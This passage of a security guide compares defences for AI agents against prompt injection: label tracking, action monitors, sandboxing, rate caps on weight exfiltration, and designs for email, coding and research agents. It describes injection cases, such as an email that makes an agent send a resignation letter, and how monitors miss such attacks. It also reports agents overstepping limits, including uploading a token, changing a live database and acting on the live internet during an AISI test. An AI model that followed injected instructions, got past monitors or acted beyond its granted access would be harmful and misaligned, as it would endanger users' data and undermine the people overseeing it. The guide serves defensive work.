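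The usual fallback is to ask the user for approval. Narisetty and colleagues object that this gives the attacker a person to deceive, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Requests based on labels could be easier to judge than a plain "Send this message?", though, because the software can show the reason for the request, such as that the address came from an outsider's email.

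### Labels that are wrong from the start

A label check depends on data being labelled correctly when it enters the system. Both systems treat the user's request as trusted, including anything she has pasted into it.

Developers can also forget to label a tool. When Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warned that the software treats an unlabelled tool's output as trusted and public. An attacker's text from such a tool would pass every integrity check. Microsoft's documentation now lists the default as untrusted and public, so it is worth checking which default a given version uses.

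The newer default is safer for integrity but still risky for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads a file of passwords, the passwords would count as public, and a rule that keeps private data out of public comments would let them through.

Even a deliberately chosen label can mark untrusted text as trusted. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This is a reasonable shortcut, but an employee may copy a customer's bug report into a private repository, and any instruction hidden in it would then be labelled as trusted.

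Labels also have to persist when one agent hands work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents, because an instruction planted in a database that one agent reads can reach the others.

### Leaks and lies that the checks miss

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret from what an agent does, even if the agent never sends the secret to anyone. Suppose a user asks the agent to visit a supplier's website whenever an invoice is for more than $10,000. The request to the website contains nothing from the invoice, so it passes every check on its contents. But whoever runs the website learns from the visit that the invoice was over $10,000.

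Security researchers call this a side channel. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels against their own system. One works through indirect dependence, as in the supplier example. In the other, the attacker triggers an error that stops the program, and can learn something from whether the later steps happen.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, has the same weakness. It guarantees only that secret data does not flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. To prevent every indirect leak, it would have to forbid almost all visible actions after the agent had read a secret, and the agent could then complete few tasks.

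Each visible yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit. An eight-character password made of random letters and digits contains about 48 bits, so an attacker would need 48 well-chosen observations to recover it. Few tasks offer that many, but an attacker who wants to know whether a company has lost a contract needs only one observation.

An attacker can mislead the user through text without using a side channel. CaMeL is not designed to prevent this, so false bank details in the stranger's email can still reach the user through the summary.

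### Use in products in 2026

Label tracking had reached products by 2026, but only as an experiment. The Python version of Microsoft's Agent Framework has included FIDES, marked as experimental, since at least May. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has a version of label tracking that the user must switch on, and Microsoft says it does not yet cover all tools. GitHub's connector for agents can attach labels to its results on request.

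CaMeL seems to be further from ordinary use. An author at the security company Sophos says in SC Media that no production-grade version exists and that no mainstream coding agent has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. That is slightly too broad, because the Agent Framework's experimental module includes a quarantined model, but it fairly describes what most companies can rely on today.

Google has adopted part of this idea in Chrome. Its browser agent has a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, whose design Google says was partly inspired by the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. According to Google, the critic receives only the metadata of a proposed action, compares it with the user's goal and can veto the action. The critic therefore doesn't read web pages, but the model that plans the actions does, so an injection can still hijack the plan. The defence then depends on the critic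 vetoing the resulting actions.

### Why a monitor with its own weights is not isolation

The Chrome critic is a good action monitor because it has its own information and can block actions. But running the monitor on different weights does not isolate the agent, which can still read the same text and reach the same tools. If the monitor wrongly allows an action, nothing else stops it.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the same distinction, classing CaMeL as a change to how an agent is built rather than how it is monitored. The researchers also built a monitor that divides roles as CaMeL does, with one model reading the untrusted content and another giving the verdict. They count the pair as a single monitor.

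Separation doesn't require different weights either. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o both to plan the actions and to read the hidden text. The same wording would probably fool both copies, but an attacker gains little by fooling the one that reads the hidden text, because it has no tools. To check whether a design isolates anything, a defender should assume that the model reading untrusted text follows every instruction in it, then list the tool calls that could still result.

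### Protecting the weight files

A model's weights are ordinary files that anyone with suitable computers can copy and run. A thief could use the model without its developer's monitors and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Most companies with a mail assistant don't hold the weights, because their agent sends requests to a model on the provider's computers. Theft matters to developers of closed models and to companies that have trained a private model.

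An outside intruder or an employee might steal model weights, and so might an agent on the developer's own network that has followed an injected instruction. OpenAI's agents collected hundreds of secrets in July 2026 even without an injected instruction.

The standard reference is still *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Their advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, reducing the number of people who can reach them and hardening the software through which people use the model.

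The most important access control for an agent is to let it use a model without letting it read the model's files. The software that serves the model can load the weights under its own account and return only text. An agent on the same network can then send the model any number of questions without permission to open the files. People who need the files should have to get a colleague's approval.

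Hardened storage protects against someone who gets past those permissions. If the developer encrypts the files, a stolen copy is useless without the key. The system holding the key can be set to release it only to machines verified to be running approved software. The weights must still be readable while the model runs, so RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts data in memory and shields it from other software on the machine.

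Restricting write access to model weights also matters, and to more companies than keeping the weights secret does. A firm that runs its own copy of a publicly available text detector doesn't need to keep the model file secret, but an agent that could overwrite the file could replace the detector with one that flags nothing. The agent's account should not have permission to change the file, and the software should check the file's hash against a saved value before loading the model.

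### How long a theft takes

A cap on outbound data limits how fast a thief can remove the weights after getting past the other defences. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. The time needed to copy it out is its size divided by the permitted rate:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

At 100 kB/s, a hundredth of that rate, it takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The same caps have very different effects on smaller files (the sizes of the invoice and the line of text are examples):

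| What leaves | Size | At 10 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 TB | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, two bytes each | 14 GB | 23 minutes | 39 hours |
| An invoice | 200 kB | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| One line with a password | 100 bytes | Instant | 0.001 seconds |

A cap only slows a theft, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices. In the two and a half days that Hugging Face's attackers had, a thief limited to 10 MB/s could copy the terabyte twice, while one limited to 100 kB/s could copy about 2% of it. In the eight weeks that OpenAI took to find the Medicare intrusion, a thief could copy almost half of it even at 100 kB/s.

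Thieves can also shorten the transfer. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, would cut it from 116 days to 58. Ten machines, each with its own 100 kB/s allowance, would finish in under 12 days, so the cap has to apply to their combined traffic. It must also cover every route out of the network, including overlooked ones like OpenAI's package store. A network cap would not stop a person from carrying out a disk.

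Anthropic and OpenAI have both described controls of this kind. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it announced limits on the rate of outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights, and explained that the weights' large size makes these limits more effective. It also required two people to authorise access. In June 2024, OpenAI had described restricting its research network to connections with listed internet addresses. The two limits complement each other, since a rate limit still restricts traffic to an address that someone listed by mistake.

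Caps on outbound data rates suit model weights because the files are enormous and rarely need to leave the machine. A machine that serves a model normally sends out text, which is tiny by comparison. At about four bytes per token, a cap of 100 kB/s allows 25,000 tokens a second. A busy service would need a higher cap, and its developer would have to watch for pieces of the weights hidden in ordinary replies, but a research cluster could work under a strict one.

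An email agent, by contrast, has to send small amounts of text to outsiders, and the text an attacker wants may be one line long. Any cap on outgoing data tight enough to stop a password would stop every email, so the defender has to restrict the recipients or track where the text came from instead. A cap would still slow down the theft of a whole mailbox, since copying five gigabytes of mail at 100 kB/s would take about 14 hours.

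## Deciding which defence to rely on and how to combine them

A monitor will eventually let a harmful call through, and a permission system will run one if its rules allow it. Most vendors and agencies that advise on agents therefore recommend using both defences, but they disagree about which one a defender should rely on when the other fails.

### What vendors and agencies advise

The specialists from Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute take the firmest position. Help Net Security quotes them as writing, "The model is never the control." They want software to refuse every tool call that no rule allows, and a person to approve any high-impact action, however confident a model is that the action is safe. Low-impact actions can run unattended if a model is highly confident they are safe. Help Net Security adds that refusal by default still works while an injection controls the model,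 and while the monitoring system is still learning what normal activity looks like.

OpenAI's advice has become more explicit over time. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) compared injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argued that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. It compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software caps the refunds. *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) said that advisory checks, such as a model that reviews proposed actions, "should never be the only protection" against effects that must not happen automatically.

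The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also prioritises limiting what an agent can do. The NCSC's David C wrote that designers should focus on ordinary code that constrains the system's actions, more than on keeping malicious text away from the model. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool. In May 2026 the NCSC co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. In August it issued interim advice to use sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. The NCSC also wants agents to be monitored. DIGIT quotes its guidance that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor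 or contain what it does.

Anthropic gives monitors more weight. It argues that an imperfect classifier is worth using if it makes unattended work much safer than having no checks. It agrees that sandboxes are safe but calls them high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The argument applies mainly to developers who would otherwise turn off every check. Anthropic doesn't offer auto mode as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems, so its position is closer to that of AWS and SANS than it first appears.

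Several of these organisations sell what they recommend, so their reasons are more useful than their conclusions. AWS developed Cedar, one of the two rule engines its specialists name, and Anthropic sells the product that includes auto mode.

### The case for relying on isolation

With isolation, a defender can work out the worst outcome in advance by listing the calls a hijacked agent could still make and deciding whether the company could survive each one. OpenAI calls the worst item on such a list the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. The list stays the same however many times the attacker tries, whereas a monitor sets no fixed limit on the damage.

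Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) argues that a text detector is usually less capable than the agent's model because it has to be fast. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a puzzle that the agent can solve but the detector cannot. A detector as capable as the agent would make every request slower and more expensive. This argument is weaker against action monitors, which judge the resulting call and do not have to solve the puzzle.

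Speed is another reason not to rely on alerts. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* warns that an agent with a database connection and internet access can read a table and send it out before a control designed for human speed reacts. An action monitor avoids this problem if it checks each call before letting it run.

Isolation also works whatever caused the harmful call, whether an injection, a misunderstanding or an overeager agent. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, Madhu Shashanka of the data-security company Concentric AI points out that an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read.

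### The case for relying on monitors

Isolation can forbid only what someone has described in advance, and people often want agents for work that nobody can describe that way. Under Progent's rules, one agent could finish only four of 60 tasks that required a change of plan. The Sophos author in SC Media, who favours containment, says that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, which suggests that users also remove limits that get in their way. If users would turn off a sandbox but leave a monitor running, the monitor may prevent more harm.

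A monitor can also check whether a permitted call fits the user's request. In an attack OpenAI demonstrated, a malicious email told its browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. A rule that allows email to colleagues would have allowed it, but a monitor that compared the letter with the user's request could easily have detected that she hadn't asked to resign.

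The same problem can arise without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, but renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

Whether a monitor is good enough depends on how much harm a miss would do. If an agent obeys 100 injections and the monitor misses 5.7% of the resulting calls, about six attacks succeed. Restoring six deleted code branches might take a few days, but six thefts of a customer database could ruin the company. A defender should use isolation to rule out harm that the company could not tolerate even once. Monitors are a reasonable main defence against reversible harm.

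### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick way to decide which powers to take away. It lists three:

- [A] processing untrustworthy inputs
- [B] access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] changing something or communicating with the outside world

Until researchers can reliably detect injection, an agent should have at most two of these powers in one session. If the task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. AWS's *Agentic security* has a similar rule, but its third power covers only external communication. Meta's version is stricter because it also covers actions such as deleting a customer's files, which an agent may be able to do even if it cannot send anything.

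Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways:

| Power removed | What the assistant can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read and answer mail from trusted senders only | It ignores strangers, and a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text |
| B | Read and answer any mail, without access to private data | It cannot use earlier messages to answer a question |
| C | Read everything, but send only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft | The resignation letter went to a trusted recipient, and people may approve drafts without reading them |

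An agent's powers can also change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access but no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate with the outside when it starts using internal systems. Any injection it read on the web is still in its context after the switch, so the switch is safe only if the agent also cannot make harmful changes to those systems.

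Meta says that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that it supplements least privilege instead of replacing it. The rule also does not measure how much access each power gives, so an agent that can read one folder and one that can read every customer record both have power B. A defender can use the rule to spot a dangerous combination, but still has to work out the worst thing the combination allows.

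### How much a second layer adds

If a text detector misses 17.8% of injections and an action monitor misses 5.7%, the two together miss about 1.0% (0.178 × 0.057) when their failures are independent. They miss 5.7% if every attack that gets past the action monitor also gets past the detector, in which case the detector adds no protection. The two miss rates come from different test sets (Horizon-Labs' detector on AgentDojo and auto mode's classifier on synthetic data leaks), so they only illustrate the range.

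The joint miss rate is the detector's miss rate multiplied by the action monitor's miss rate on the attacks that the detector missed:

| Action monitor's miss rate on attacks the detector missed | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (independent failures) | 1.0% |
| 15% | 2.7% |
| 32% (complete overlap) | 5.7% |

The joint miss rate applies to an attacker who sends injections without first testing them against the detector. An attacker who can download the detector will send only those that pass it. The action monitor is then the only working layer, with the miss rate in the left-hand column. With complete overlap, 32% of these attacks would get through, compared with the monitor's overall rate of 5.7%.

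Anthropic says that auto mode's two layers "compound", because the classifier never receives the text that got past the detector. That is a good reason to expect the layers to miss fewer of the same attacks, but Anthropic gives no miss rate for the combination, and its detector only adds a warning.

Some attacks are likely to get past both layers. OpenAI describes one that outside researchers reported in 2025, in which an email posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring. Alongside ordinary tasks, the email said that the user's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for detailed research on the day's emails about a new employee process. The email looks like routine office correspondence, so a text detector has little to flag. The submission also looks like part of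 the research, so an action monitor could easily allow it.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers can be used to estimate how much a classifier's errors overlap with a human reviewer's. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have approved about 100 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They approved 110, so they caught only 5% of the classifier's misses, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it depends on only six refusals and is not direct evidence of how the errors of two automated monitors would overlap.

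Adding a layer also adds false alarms. In a task with twenty tool outputs and twenty tool calls, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Adding an action monitor that wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls increases that chance to about 25%. The defender can easily predict this increase, but has to measure how much the two layers' missed attacks overlap to know how much protection the monitor adds.

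A defender can measure how much the two layers' failures overlap by running every test attack past both, even when the first layer flags it, and counting the attacks that both miss. At the miss rates above, 500 attacks are enough to distinguish independent failures, which would produce about five joint misses, from completely overlapping ones, which would produce about 28.

This calculation does not apply to policy checks, because the wording of an injection does not affect them. It therefore makes sense to use isolation to remove calls first, then test the monitors on the calls that remain.

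### An email assistant

Suppose a user wants an assistant to summarise her inbox and answer mail, including mail from strangers. With ordinary permissions, the worst the assistant can do is send any of her private messages to anyone.

Summaries are easy to isolate because the assistant can write them in a session with no tool for sending. The screen that displays them should not load images or links that the assistant wrote, since a web address can carry stolen data. Replies are harder to isolate. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under that principle, the session that handles a stranger's email would receive only that conversation and could reply only to the stranger. A hijacked reply could then reveal only what the stranger had already seen, though it could still promise a refund.

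Many useful replies need information from elsewhere in the mailbox, such as a delivery date in a courier's message. Without it, the assistant could do little more than acknowledge strangers' emails. If the assistant can read the rest of the mailbox, the worst permitted action is sending a reply that includes another customer's private data.

An action monitor can compare the draft with the stranger's question and flag anything unrelated. Ordinary code can list the other messages the session opened. Before the assistant sends such a draft, the user should review it alongside that list and approve it. She should also approve permanent deletions and any attachment going to a new recipient. The assistant should have no tool for setting up automatic forwarding of future mail, because it is very dangerous and rarely necessary.

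The user's instructions affect how well the monitor works. OpenAI advises against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. Such broad requests also give the monitor almost nothing to compare a tool call with.

No approval step will catch false bank details in a summary if the user believes them, so she should confirm any change of account by calling the supplier on a number she already has. The log should link each sent message to the emails the agent had read in that session, so the company can find other users who received the same attack.

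### A coding agent

In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. But the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test.

A sandbox with a short list of approved destinations and no production credentials rules out the worst outcomes. Anthropic has recorded agents uploading an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and attempting to change a live database's structure. Agents without access to the token or the database could not have done these things. Repository rules can also prevent an agent from merging its own changes.

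A proxy that adds credentials to an agent's requests to other services does not always keep those credentials safe. The Sophos author in SC Media points out that the agent still writes the request, so a hijacked agent could send it to the attacker's server, and a general-purpose proxy would attach the credential. He recommends a separate program that offers a fixed set of operations and makes each call itself, so the agent cannot choose where the credential goes.

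The agent still has to edit and run code to fix anything. The worst permitted action is therefore a harmful change that passes the tests and is then merged into the live product by a developer. Meta suggests that an internal coding agent should read only material from trusted authors. This works for a company's own code, but an agent that reads the documentation of public packages has all three powers again.

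An action monitor can check installations and uploads, but it may miss a malicious download that looks like normal setup. Trial runs also work well here. Auto mode does not check edits inside the project, so the pull request needs its own review. Ordinary code can highlight changes to tests, build scripts and the list of packages, and a model can look for suspicious changes elsewhere.

A person should approve new packages, merges, releases and any change to a live database. The agent can do most other work unattended, since the worst result of a mistake is usually a discarded branch. For that work, a monitor can be the main defence.

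The log should connect each merged change to the session that produced it, and record which files that session read and which packages it installed. If a package later turns out to be malicious, the company can then find every affected branch. Permissions also need regular review. OpenAI warns that an update can add write access to a connection that was previously read-only. Any new action should stay disabled until someone has reviewed it.

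### A research agent near model weights

Suppose an AI laboratory has an agent that reads papers and web pages, writes code and runs experiments on the cluster that stores the laboratory's model weights. With broad permissions, the worst the agent could do is send the weights to an outsider. It could also corrupt a training run without anyone noticing.

Agents can escape the limits of a research system, as happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI calls the actions autonomous, so they are not evidence about prompt injection, but a hijacked agent could have reached the internet the same way.

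AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In an hour, a thief limited to 10 MB/s could copy 36 GB, which is more than enough for a 7-billion-parameter model but less than 4% of a one-terabyte model. At 100 kB/s, the thief could copy only 0.36 GB. The loss could be larger if the thief started long before anyone noticed.

The laboratory can use one agent to read the web and another that never does to work on the cluster. Red Hat describes a design in which the first agent passes on only structured data of approved types, with no free text. This prevents an injected instruction from reaching the second agent, but it also loses context. A paper's method is hard to fit into fixed fields, so a researcher may have to read the first agent's summary and write the cluster agent's instructions herself.

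Experiments that use only a model's answers can run without access to its files. Fine-tuning and studies of a model's internal activations need that access, but the laboratory can run these jobs under a separate account with no internet connection, keep any new weights in the same protected storage and release only small results files. The remaining risks are that a job hides data in its results, reports false findings or damages a training run.

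A monitor can check each job's code before the job runs and look for results that are larger than the experiment needs. It should also add up the data that all the agents send out. The laboratory should not rely on this monitor alone to protect the weights, since nobody can take back a stolen copy.

Two people should approve any export of weights. At least one person should approve new network routes, higher limits on outgoing data, and changes to the monitors or logs. The log should combine records from the storage system and the network, so that investigators can work out which jobs opened the weights and how much data left afterwards.

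The laboratory also needs a fast way to stop the agent. CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug". OpenAI warns that this means both ending the task and revoking the agent's credentials, because an access token may still work in another service after the task ends, and revoking a credential does not stop a job already running. OpenAI also recommends drills that include an attempted transfer of sensitive data, and the laboratory should hold one before giving the agent access to the cluster.
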